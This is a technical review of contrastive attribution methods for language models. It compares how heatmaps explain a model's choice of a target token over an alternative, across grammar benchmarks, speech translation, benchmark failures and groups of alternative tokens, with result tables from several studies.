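| Set | Distance | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
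|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, noun | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| "Often", not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Verb needing a living thing | 3.3 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Subject and verb with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
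| Repeated names | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across the nine BLiMP sets, Logit averages 0.72 and ALTI-Logit 0.70, compared with 0.63 for erasure. ALTI-Logit does best where the deciding word is far away or another noun could mislead the model. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, it picks out "report", while the gradient methods and erasure miss it and disagree with each other. But the gradient norm does best on "ever" and on verbs that need a living thing, and the simpler Logit does best on determiners.

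The same results are also a partial replication of Yin and Neubig's, since both studies used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. On the nine sets they share, contrastive erasure averages 0.63 in both. But contrastive gradient times input averages 0.61 in Yin and Neubig's results and only 0.51 in Ferrando and colleagues', the same as random scores. The studies differ in some details, such as the average distances, but it isn't clear why the gap is so large. Ferrando and colleagues tested only contrastive maps, so their results can't confirm that contrastive maps are better than ordinary ones.

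They also found that the deciding words' contributions tended to be smaller in sentences where the model preferred the ungrammatical word. This connects the scores to the model's behaviour, which comparing them with marked words alone doesn't do. Even so, they recommend using ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool alongside other methods, and warn against treating it as a definitive explanation.

### Natural sentences and newer models

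BLiMP's sentences are short and follow templates. In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one distracting noun like "lights" between the subject and the verb. For sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, they attributed the difference between that form's logit and the opposite form's logit. The table gives the MRR of the subject.

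| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 but AttnLRP did best on Llama, since the two architectures have similar components. One clue is that on Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

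The table also shows that contrast can't make up for a poor attribution method. Gradient times input explains the same logit difference as the other methods but is barely better than random. Even in the better maps, the subject received at most about 40% of the total positive score on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, so a reader would still see several other words highlighted.

Arras and colleagues also found an error in the earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues, which used similar sentences. Its labels marked the first subject in the sentence, which could belong to a different verb. With the corrected dataset, ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. That difference is larger than most gaps between good methods in the table, so a ranking based on labeled words depends heavily on correct labels.

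These later results don't settle whether contrastive attribution works better than non-contrastive attribution on newer models. Arras and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both compared contrastive maps only with other contrastive maps. Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to recent models' failures on standard benchmarks and found it informative in some cases but not in others.

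### What a faithfulness test would add

All the grammar tests give a map a higher score for highlighting the word that an English speaker would point to, so they measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) make this criticism of both Yin and Neubig's and Ferrando and colleagues' work in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*.

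In "Many people have", for example, we can't determine from the label whether the model relied on "Many" or "people". A faithfulness test would change each word and measure the effect on the model's preference for "have" over "has". If changing "Many" had the larger effect, a map with "Many" ranked first would be right, even though it would count as wrong in the grammar test.

Feng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 11 BLiMP sets, using GPT-2, GPT-J, BLOOM, Pythia and LLaMA 2. They replaced every token of the prompt with a meaningless space, then restored the original tokens in steps of 20%, starting with those the map ranked highest. After each step they measured the target's share of the combined probability of target and foil. A better map makes this share rise faster. A second version of the test removes the highest-ranked tokens first.

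Feng and colleagues' own method, Token Distribution Dynamics, uses the model's next-token probabilities after every token in the prompt. In its simplest form, a token's score is how much adding that token changes the difference between the target's probability and the foil's. For "Tracy praises those lucky", "those" gets a high score if it makes "guys" much more probable relative to "guy". The method needs only one run of the model, because a transformer computes a prediction at every position. Feng and colleagues report that it beat existing methods by a wide margin.

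Prompts full of spaces have the usual drawback of being unlike normal text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured this problem on movie reviews with Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They counted an altered review as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For the version trained to follow instructions, replacing important tokens with a mask symbol made over 90% of the reviews abnormal. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, no kind of replacement made more than 2.3% of them abnormal.

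They solve this by having a second language model rewrite the important tokens. They mask the top 10% of tokens in a contrastive map and ask the second model to fill the gaps so that the text fits the foil label, such as "negative" instead of "positive". If the first model's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The better the map, the fewer tokens the second model should have to replace. With these rewrites, only 1% to 11% of the reviews were abnormal, even for the instruction-following version.

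The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, with the smallest of three rewriting models. Lower is better.

| Contrastive method | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
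| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

The gradient norm performed best on both sets of reviews, although it was among the worst methods in the tests on determiners. On news topics, which had four classes, no method did much better than random. The methods were generally even less effective for the instruction-following model.

The poor result for Integrated Gradients may be partly due to how they computed it. They used five steps along the path, but its inventors recommend at least 20. They also rescaled the target's map and the foil's map separately before subtracting, which stops shared evidence from cancelling exactly. In the toy example with "barking" and "crying", separate rescaling would give "from" a score of −0.10 instead of 0.

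Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't include ordinary maps either, and contrast should make little difference with only two labels. The missing experiment is to rank the same tokens by an ordinary map and by a contrastive one, change them in each order, and compare the effects on a choice between two vocabulary tokens. If the test measured only the preference for the target over the foil, the contrastive map would have an advantage, because that preference is what it attributes. Measuring the target's own probability as well would show how much of the ordinary evidence the contrastive map leaves out.

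## Choosing the alternative token

In the toy example, the map highlighted only "dog" when the foil was "crying" and only "from" when the foil was "bark". Researchers have taken foils from four main sources, and each leads to a different question.

| Source of the foil | Example | Question the map answers |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal pair | "guys", not "guy" | What made the noun plural? |
| The runner-up | "barking", not the model's second choice | What put this token ahead of its closest rival? |
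| The model's choice without some of its context | "elles", not "ils" | What did the context change? |
| The reference answer | A wrong digit, not the right one | Why did the model make this mistake? |

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, quotes Lipton's test for a sensible contrastive question. The fact (what happened) and the foil (the alternative that didn't) should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two candidates for the same next token share the same prompt, so for a language model the test has to consider how much of the evidence in the prompt supports both.

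### Minimal pairs in text and speech

The contrast is clearest with a minimal pair, because the analyst knows in advance which property separates the two words. But someone has to supply the pairs. Many words also consist of several tokens, a problem Yin and Neubig avoided by using only single-token targets and foils.

Conti and colleagues found an example in speech translation where the foil's probability was misleading. A speaker called herself "the classic Asian student", and the model wrote the Italian feminine "studentessa" as two tokens, "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the probabilities of these tokens gives 0.899. The masculine foil, "studente", is just the first token of the feminine word and has a probability of 0.908, so it seems more likely than the word the model wrote. When Conti and colleagues also required the next token to start a new word, the probability of the masculine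 form fell to 0.004. This correction reversed the ranking of the two forms for fewer than ten words in their data, so it made little difference to their averages.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of pair to study how speech models choose the gender of words that refer to the speaker. "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but Italian requires either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato". The contrastive maps gave the highest scores to frequencies between 350 and 2,500 Hz, which contain the resonances of the vocal tract, and lower scores to the pitch range of 80 to 350 Hz. Earlier work had assumed that models rely on pitch.

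The maps also showed when in the recording the model found this information. Conti and colleagues masked 1–20% of each recording, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and looked at the cases where the predicted gender changed. In the model with the better gender accuracy, "I" was the top-scoring word in 36–46% of these cases, depending on the language, compared with 25–33% of all cases. "I" refers to the person whose gender the model needs, and although the written word is gender-neutral, a recording of it carries the speaker's voice.

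Masking changed the gender in 37–47% of cases, so these findings describe fewer than half of the model's choices. They also describe feminine words better than masculine ones. In the more accurate model, masking changed 52–67% of feminine predictions and 19–25% of masculine ones. The model seems to use the masculine as a default. Without any audio, it gave the masculine form an average of 74–81% of the two forms' combined probability. The model may therefore need no evidence from the recording to choose a masculine word, and an input heatmap cannot show a default.

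Comparing only two tokens also leaves out all the other options. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their maps compare only masculine and feminine forms, so the maps can't explain why a model didn't choose a gender-neutral wording.

### Runners-up, synonyms and spelling variants

Choosing the runner-up, the token with the second-highest logit, requires no knowledge of grammar. The runner-up is always the model's strongest alternative, but it may differ only trivially from the top token.

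A synonym can be a poor choice of alternative token. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that tokens with the same meaning, such as "PC" and "computer", compete for the same position. Contrasting these two explains the choice of wording, but it cancels the evidence that the text is about a computer, which is probably what most readers want to see.

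Spelling variants are even less useful as alternatives. Vocabularies often contain the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If the runner-up to "barking" were "Barking", the words "from", "dog" and "stop" would support both equally, and all three would score zero. In a real model, the scores would differ slightly from zero, and the heatmap would make these small differences look large because heatmaps usually rescale their colours.

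The runner-up may even be the beginning of the same word. The model could follow "bark" with "ing", for example, so "bark" is not necessarily the wrong form of the verb. An analyst can avoid such cases by going down the ranking until a token clearly leads to a different word. The analyst must then judge which differences matter, so the choice of foil is no longer automatic.

### The token a model would write without its context

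Sarti and colleagues use the model to choose the foil. Their method, PECoRe, is for models that use earlier text as context, such as translation systems that read the preceding sentences as well as the current one.

PECoRe first looks for words that depended on the context. The model translates a sentence with its context, then processes the same translation without the context. At each position, PECoRe compares the model's next-token probabilities in the two runs. In the main tests, it selected tokens whose change was more than one standard deviation above the average for the sentence.

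PECoRe then explains each selected token. In one example, the context leads the model to write "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), with the feminine "elles". Given the same beginning, "Sont-", but no context, the model would have continued with the masculine "ils". The target is therefore "elles" and the foil is "ils". PECoRe scores the context words and keeps those with unusually high scores.

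This can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for. In one Wikipedia passage, the model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00" with context and as "26" without it. PECoRe linked the colon to "10:00", the starting time given in the previous sentence. In another passage, the model used "elles" for a king and a woman named Elizabeth, although French uses "ils" for a mixed group. The method traced this error to "a mob of market women" in the previous sentence.

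Even a near-synonym can be an informative alternative when the question is why the model chose a particular wording. For example, a model translating "rotation" into Turkish could have used either "rotasyon" or "döngü". It chose "rotasyon" because a form of that word had appeared in the previous sentence.

When the model would have written the same token without the context, the foil is identical to the target, so their logits don't differ. On a set of French pronouns, one of the models was right in 83% of translations but needed the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, it would have been right without the context, often because it defaults to the masculine. Sarti and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing probabilities with and without the context, which usually differ even when the top token is the same.

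However, one of the two scores they attribute loses its contrast as a result. It is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. The second probability comes from a run that contains no context, so its gradient with respect to a context token $c$ is zero:

$$\nabla_c \big( p_t^{\text{with}} - p_t^{\text{without}} \big) = \nabla_c\, p_t^{\text{with}}$$

This is the ordinary gradient of the target's probability. Comparing the runs helps to find "elles", but the map combines the evidence for a plural pronoun with the evidence for a feminine one. Attributing the logit difference between "elles" and "ils" within the run with context would separate the two. The other score compares the two runs' whole probability distributions and doesn't simplify to this gradient.

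Sarti and colleagues tested both scores against context words that people had marked in 650 English–French examples. Both were among the most reliable options, although the results varied widely between sentences. Agreement with the human labels fell when PECoRe identified the context-sensitive words itself, especially for pronouns.

### Finding a correct alternative to a model's mistake

The natural alternative token for studying an error is a correct one. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to attribute the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of a correct one, so inputs with positive scores support the mistake and those with negative scores support the correction. They studied failures on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (acting as an agent), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (writing code). Qwen3-4B produced the failures on GAIA2, and Qwen3-0.6B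 produced the others.

A failed response may contain hundreds of tokens, so four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each proposed the first token where it went wrong. People then checked the cases where at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56–74% of cases, and tokens at most three positions apart in 87–89%. People approved 86–97% of these looser matches. Three positions is a generous margin, though, because each map explains the choice at a single position.

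To find the foil, Tan and colleagues went through the model's ten most probable tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that would put the response back on course. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They required that substituting the foil actually recover the correct course. This should exclude synonyms and respellings of the mistake, because they would lead to the same failure. However, an appendix describes a weaker test, whether the token would plausibly lead to a better continuation, so it is unclear how strictly they applied the requirement.

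They also required a logit difference of more than 1. The table shows why they excluded most failures.

| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Response never ended | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No first wrong token found | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No suitable foil found | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
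| **Usable pairs** | **20.8%** | **17.0%** | **40.7%** | **19.6%** |

The figures are approximate, since the IFEval percentages add up to 107%, but they show that the biggest obstacle was usually the lack of a suitable foil. In many failures, changing a single token would not have prevented the mistake, so the maps cover only a minority of mistakes, which are unusually easy to locate and correct.

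### What the maps of benchmark failures revealed

Tan and colleagues judged that the heatmap alone revealed the problem in most of the usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. They analyse 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus in an appendix, and the heatmap was enough in 34 of them. The percentages for those three benchmarks imply roughly 145 cases, and the paper doesn't explain why the appendix covers so many fewer.

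The most common problem was that relevant words had too little influence, as when the word "commas" did not count against a forbidden comma. In other cases, irrelevant tokens had too much influence. One coding task asked for the even digits between two numbers that could come in either order. The program needed to start its range at the smaller number, with "min", but Qwen3-0.6B started it at "a", the first number. The "(a" in the function's definition had a high score in the heatmap. The same token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

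These diagnoses depend on human judgement. Two annotators independently decided whether each failure was visible in the heatmap, only in a more detailed trace through the layers, or in neither. They initially agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases. The labels also assume that the annotators know which words the model should have used, so they measure plausibility.

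The way the cases were selected also makes the most common diagnosis less surprising. Every case had a logit difference above 1 in favour of the mistake, so the evidence for the correct token must have been too weak overall. The heatmap only adds which words didn't provide that evidence.

A masking test gives better evidence that the maps identify tokens the model used. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked tokens in order of their scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. They suggest using such maps to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. But the test didn't require the correct token to become the top choice. It also didn't include random masking or non-contrastive maps, so it doesn't show how much the contrast helped.

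### Where the maps were uninformative

Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance from layer to layer. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to compute 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, but wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". An input map can show that the model used the right numbers, but not that it miscalculated. In another failure, most of the preference for the wrong token came from the special token at the start of the text, and hardly any from the reasoning in the prompt.

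Even a sensible-looking heatmap can leave the mistake unexplained. One prompt contained instructions to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets, but the model repeated the request and then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. In the heatmap, the word "First" in the prompt had a large positive score, while the brackets and the word "brackets" had substantial negative scores. The instruction about brackets therefore influenced the model, but the logit for "First" was still 5.25 higher than the logit for the brackets. In the trace, the brackets moved ahead at layer 16 and "First" overtook them in later layers. This locates the mistake more precisely, but doesn't explain why the later layers favoured "First".

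### The same mistakes in other models

Keeping the same target and foil allows comparison between models. When Tan and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, most of the logit differences fell, and the larger models corrected most of the mistakes. The instruction's total score was not negative in the smallest model but clearly negative in the larger ones. Where the larger models still made the mistake, the scores barely changed.

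They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through training, using failures from an early checkpoint. The logit differences fell steadily. The scores fell most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of supervised fine-tuning, and fell sharply again between 8,000 and 10,000. Both drops came mainly from the user's query and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more gradually.

We should expect part of this pattern whatever the model learned. Attribution scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so their total has to fall when a model corrects a mistake. How the change is divided among the instruction, the query and the answer is more informative.

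### Results with other foils

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their conclusions depended on the exact foil. They chose three other foils for each of 12 random failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores were the same as with the original foil. They conclude that their qualitative findings are stable and that they could relax the recovery rule.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because all the maps for a given failure share the same target. Positive scores are evidence for that target, so we would expect them to overlap. The foil matters more for the negative scores, which show the evidence for the correct alternative. The most common diagnosis, that relevant words had too little influence, depends on the negative scores, but Tan and colleagues don't report how much those overlap.

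### Fixing both tokens in advance

Changing the input or the model can change which alternative token scores highest. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the correct answer as the target and the highest-scoring alternative in the original run as the foil, and keeps this pair throughout.

Researchers tried to predict how replacing some of the experts in two mixture-of-experts models would change the logit difference. They used 158 multiple-choice questions and tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which are the same type of model as OLMoE.

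They fix the pair because a changing foil would add abrupt changes of its own. Suppose the logits of A, B and C are 7, 5 and 4, and an intervention gradually raises C to 7. The difference between A and B stays at 2 throughout. The difference between A and its highest-scoring alternative also starts at 2, but it falls once C passes 5 and ends at 0.

Mixture-of-experts models already produce sudden changes, because replacing one expert can make later layers select different ones. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues kept the later selections fixed. The average error of a gradient-based prediction on Qwen3.6 fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 logits, while the effects being predicted kept 91% of their size. This suggests that expert switching caused most of the error. If the alternative token had also been allowed to change, some of the error could have come from that change.

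The same reasoning applies to erasure. Removing an input word can change which token is the runner-up, and if the foil changed with it, the scores within a single heatmap would be measured against different foils.

A fixed pair doesn't show when a third token catches up, as C does with A in the example. For this reason, Xu and colleagues say that they predict changes in one logit difference, not whether the model's answer is correct. The strongest rival in their setup can also be a token that isn't one of the answer options, and the contrast then partly measures whether the model tends to reply with an option at all.

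### Does the analyst's choice decide the answer?

One objection to contrastive attribution is that the result depends on the analyst, who could try several foils and publish only the map that supports a favourite theory.

According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, most authors in this field hold that "why" questions imply a contrasting case, or foil, even when nobody states it. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

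The same explanation can be right for one foil and wrong for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Mr Jones opens a window because he is hot, which doesn't explain why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, the high score for "from" doesn't explain why the model didn't write "crying".

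*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* also describes the view that not all questions are contrastive. On this view, contrastive questions usually follow a surprise, whereas some people ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. But an ordinary heatmap doesn't give that chain either. A logit map leaves the comparison unstated, and a gradient map of the log-probability averages over all the rival tokens.

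The reply shows that a question needs a foil, but it doesn't show that the analyst has chosen the foil the reader has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer an unstated foil, using 15 short scenarios and 200 participants in four groups. One group judged which alternative the person asking "why" had in mind. The other three groups respectively judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to the actual event, and what could have happened instead. The inferred foils best matched the judgements of what could have happened instead, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what was likely to happen next.

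This suggests that neither of the simplest automatic choices is a safe guess. A minimal pair is chosen for its similarity and a runner-up for its probability under the model, so neither choice accounts for what the reader expected. Language models don't reliably guess the foil either. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two smaller models chose it in 5 and 6. It would be safer to have the user of an attribution tool supply the foil.

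The objection is therefore right that the foil affects the map, but two analysts who use different foils are asking different questions, so they aren't contradicting each other. Nguyen similarly argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies what they explain. The serious risk is that an analyst chooses the foil after seeing the maps, or shows a heatmap without naming the foil. Choosing both tokens by a published rule before computing any scores removes most of the freedom to pick a foil that suits the results. A broader claim about why a model made a mistake should also hold for several plausible foils, and for the negative scores as well as the positive ones.

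## Explaining groups of alternatives

Each foil is an alternative to compare with the predicted token, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers 49,999 foils. Many of these comparisons are nearly the same. After "Can you stop the dog from", the words "bark", "barks" and "barked" all have the wrong ending, so the maps that contrast them with "barking" would probably all highlight "from". Grouping similar foils leaves few enough comparisons for a person to read.

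### Clustering foils by their evidence

Yin and Neubig grouped foils automatically. Their targets were the 10 most frequent words of each major word class, and their foils were the 10,000 most frequent tokens. For each target, they drew 500 random sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and computed one contrastive map per foil for each sentence. They then joined each foil's 500 maps end to end into one vector. Two foils have similar vectors if the same input words favour the target over both.

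The last step was k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The table shows some of the clusters for GPT-2, next to the tokens whose embeddings are closest to each cluster's first foil.

| Target | Foils in one cluster | Closest embeddings to the first foil |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | he, they, we, it |
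| man | fruit, mouse, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, doors, teeth | tab, apps, files, browser |
| go | doesn, causes, looks, needs | isn, didn, does, don |

Words with similar embeddings tend to share a topic, so "fruit" is close to "tomato". But "fruit" is in a cluster with "ship" and "acid". These three words have little in common except that none of them is a person or an animal, though the cluster also contains exceptions such as "mouse" and "fish". "Tabs" is in a cluster with "doors" and "teeth" because all three are plural.

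The input words that matter for a target can depend on which cluster it is compared with. When "page" was compared with other singular nouns, words with a related meaning, such as "sheet" and "clicking", had high scores. When it was compared with plural nouns, the important word was the determiner, such as "a". For "girl", the important words were ones like "Veronica" and "she" when the cluster was men's names, and words for what people do, such as "invented", when the cluster was objects. An ordinary attribution map for "girl" would mix all of these.

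Other clusters are hard to interpret. The ones shown for "back", "his" and "five" consist mostly of very common words like "the", "to" and "not". Yin and Neubig say that words other than numbers often form a cluster when the target is a number, but their cluster for "five" also contains "1" and "2". They found no clusters that separated singular from plural pronouns. They also don't measure how many clusters match a recognisable distinction.

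For gradient times input, the target's own map cancels when we compare the contrastive maps of two foils, so unless the maps are rescaled first, the target affects the clusters only through the choice of sentences.

### Splitting one choice with the chain rule

Clustering starts from thousands of separate contrasts. We can also attribute the probability of a whole group directly. Let $G$ be a group of tokens that includes the target $t$, and let $p(G)$ be the sum of their probabilities. By the chain rule of probability,

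$$\log p_t = \log p(G) + \log p(t \mid G), \qquad p(t \mid G) = \frac{p_t}{p(G)}$$

If $G$ contains all the "-ing" forms, this becomes

$$\log p(\text{barking}) = \log p(\text{-ing form}) + \log p(\text{barking} \mid \text{-ing form})$$

The first term concerns the verb's ending, and the second concerns which "-ing" verb the model chose. The equation holds for every input, so with either erasure or gradient times input, the two terms' maps add up exactly to the ordinary map of the log-probability.

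Choosing a class first and then a word is an old idea. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* describes models that predict the next word's part of speech and then the word given that part of speech. Unlike a transformer, those models computed the two steps separately.

The four-token toy example illustrates the split. The numbers are invented, as before, and each score is the log-probability lost by erasing the word.

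| Attributed score | from | dog | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of an "-ing" form | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Log-probability of "barking", given an "-ing" form | 0 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| **Log-probability of "barking"** | **0.57** | **0.62** | **0.17** |

The split shows that although "from" and "dog" have similar totals, "from" accounts for the ending, while "dog" and "stop" account for the action. "Dog" is very slightly negative in the first row because it supports "bark" as much as "barking", but supports the other two "-ing" verbs less.

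Suppose we again add 100 tokens that the prompt doesn't support, none of them "-ing" forms. The scores in the first row rise to 1.66, 0.17 and 0.08, but the second row doesn't change, because the choice within a group depends only on the logits in that group. With the split, a larger vocabulary therefore affects only the answer to the first question.

For gradients, it helps to use log-odds. The logit of a group is the logarithm of its summed exponentials:

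$$z_G = \log \sum_{v \in G} e^{z_v}$$

The log-odds of one group against another are the difference between their logits, as for two single tokens. The gradient of the log-odds is the difference between two probability-weighted averages of the tokens' logit gradients, one over each group. In the toy example, comparing the "-ing" forms with "bark" gives gradient-times-input scores of 4 for "from", −0.32 for "dog" and −0.11 for "stop". Comparing "barking" with the other two "-ing" verbs gives 0 for "from", 1.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "stop". "From" therefore scores highest when the ending is considered separately, although it came last under the gradient of the plain log-probability. Each comparison takes one backward pass, however many tokens the groups contain.

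### Which tokens to count

The simplest useful group contains the different spellings of one word. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space. Doing this before attribution would keep "Barking" from counting as an alternative to "barking".

Words that consist of several tokens are harder to include in a group. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, showed that many recent linguistic studies had computed word probabilities incorrectly from token probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, which is meant to keep longer words from being at a disadvantage, can also bias the comparison. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tried this on verbs whose singular form has two tokens and whose plural form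 has one. After the early stages of training, the singular form always had the higher average, probably because the second token is easy to predict given the first, which raises the average. A group score built on such averages would favour the singular regardless of the prompt.

Some words are also hard to group. "Houses" can be a plural noun or a singular verb, and a group of all tokens ending in "-ing" would include "morning" and "nothing".

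### Singular verbs against plural verbs

The most detailed work on token groups in language models concerns verb number. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compared the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. They argue that a single pair isn't enough, because "is" and "are" often begin a progressive form like "is running", so contrasting only these two can pick up evidence about more than number. They left out verbs that split into several tokens in either form, such as "upholds", and words that are usually nouns.

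They also decided against simply adding up the probabilities. "Is" and "are", "has" and "have", and "does" and "do" are so frequent that they would dominate the sums. Their score instead adds up the log-ratio of each pair,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{singular form})}{p(\text{plural form})}$$

with weights and penalties that reduce the influence of improbable verbs and of side effects on other words. The weights matter because rare verbs are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the small model Pythia-70m gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. But the weighting is mild. By their formula, a pair with a combined probability of 0.01% still gets a quarter of the weight of a pair with 10%.

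Summing the probabilities in a group measures how likely the model is to choose from that group, and only the sum fits the chain rule. Averaging their logarithms instead measures whether the evidence shifts the whole group, including words the model would hardly ever write here. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, use an average of this kind for classifiers and call it a balance. Up to a constant factor, it is the average logit of one group minus the average logit of the other. A balance suits small groups of comparable tokens. If one group is the rest of the vocabulary, it amounts to subtracting the plain average of all the foils, which hardly changes the target's logit map.

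Solinsky and Pakhomov used their score to find out how the subject noun determines the verb. They took pairs of prompts such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into separate features. They replaced the value of one feature of the subject noun with its value in the other prompt, and measured how much of the gap between the two prompts' scores this closed. The table shows the strongest feature in each model's embeddings for prompts of this type.

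| Model | Plural prompt, feature set to singular value | Singular prompt, feature set to plural value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 56% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 69% |

A single feature of one input word therefore accounts for about half of the preference for plural verbs in all three models. Almost every number feature they found in the embeddings marked the plural, and only one, in Llama, marked the singular. They conclude that the models treat the singular as the default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion for an older recurrent model by dividing the logits of the two verb forms among the input words. The plural verb depended mostly on the plural subject, while the singular verb also received strong contributions from words that have no number. A group map should therefore point more clearly to the subject when the verb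 is plural.

### A trained output layer for number and gender

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used a different method for the same two groups. In their example, the prompt "At the polling station people" is followed by "vote". "People" makes the verb plural, while "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". To isolate number, they replaced the model's output layer with one that had only two outputs, singular and plural, and trained it while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They built a similar layer for masculine and feminine pronouns, and attributed the outputs of both layers.

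A map passed the test if its highest-scoring noun had the predicted grammatical number. On newspaper sentences, a transformer's maps passed in 84% of cases with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, 73% with Integrated Gradients, and 55% with a plain gradient method. Random scores would pass in about half. For gender in longer documents, the same methods passed in 96%, 83% and 67% of cases. The main results don't include maps of the original output layer, so they show which attribution methods work on a grouped output but not how much the grouping helped.

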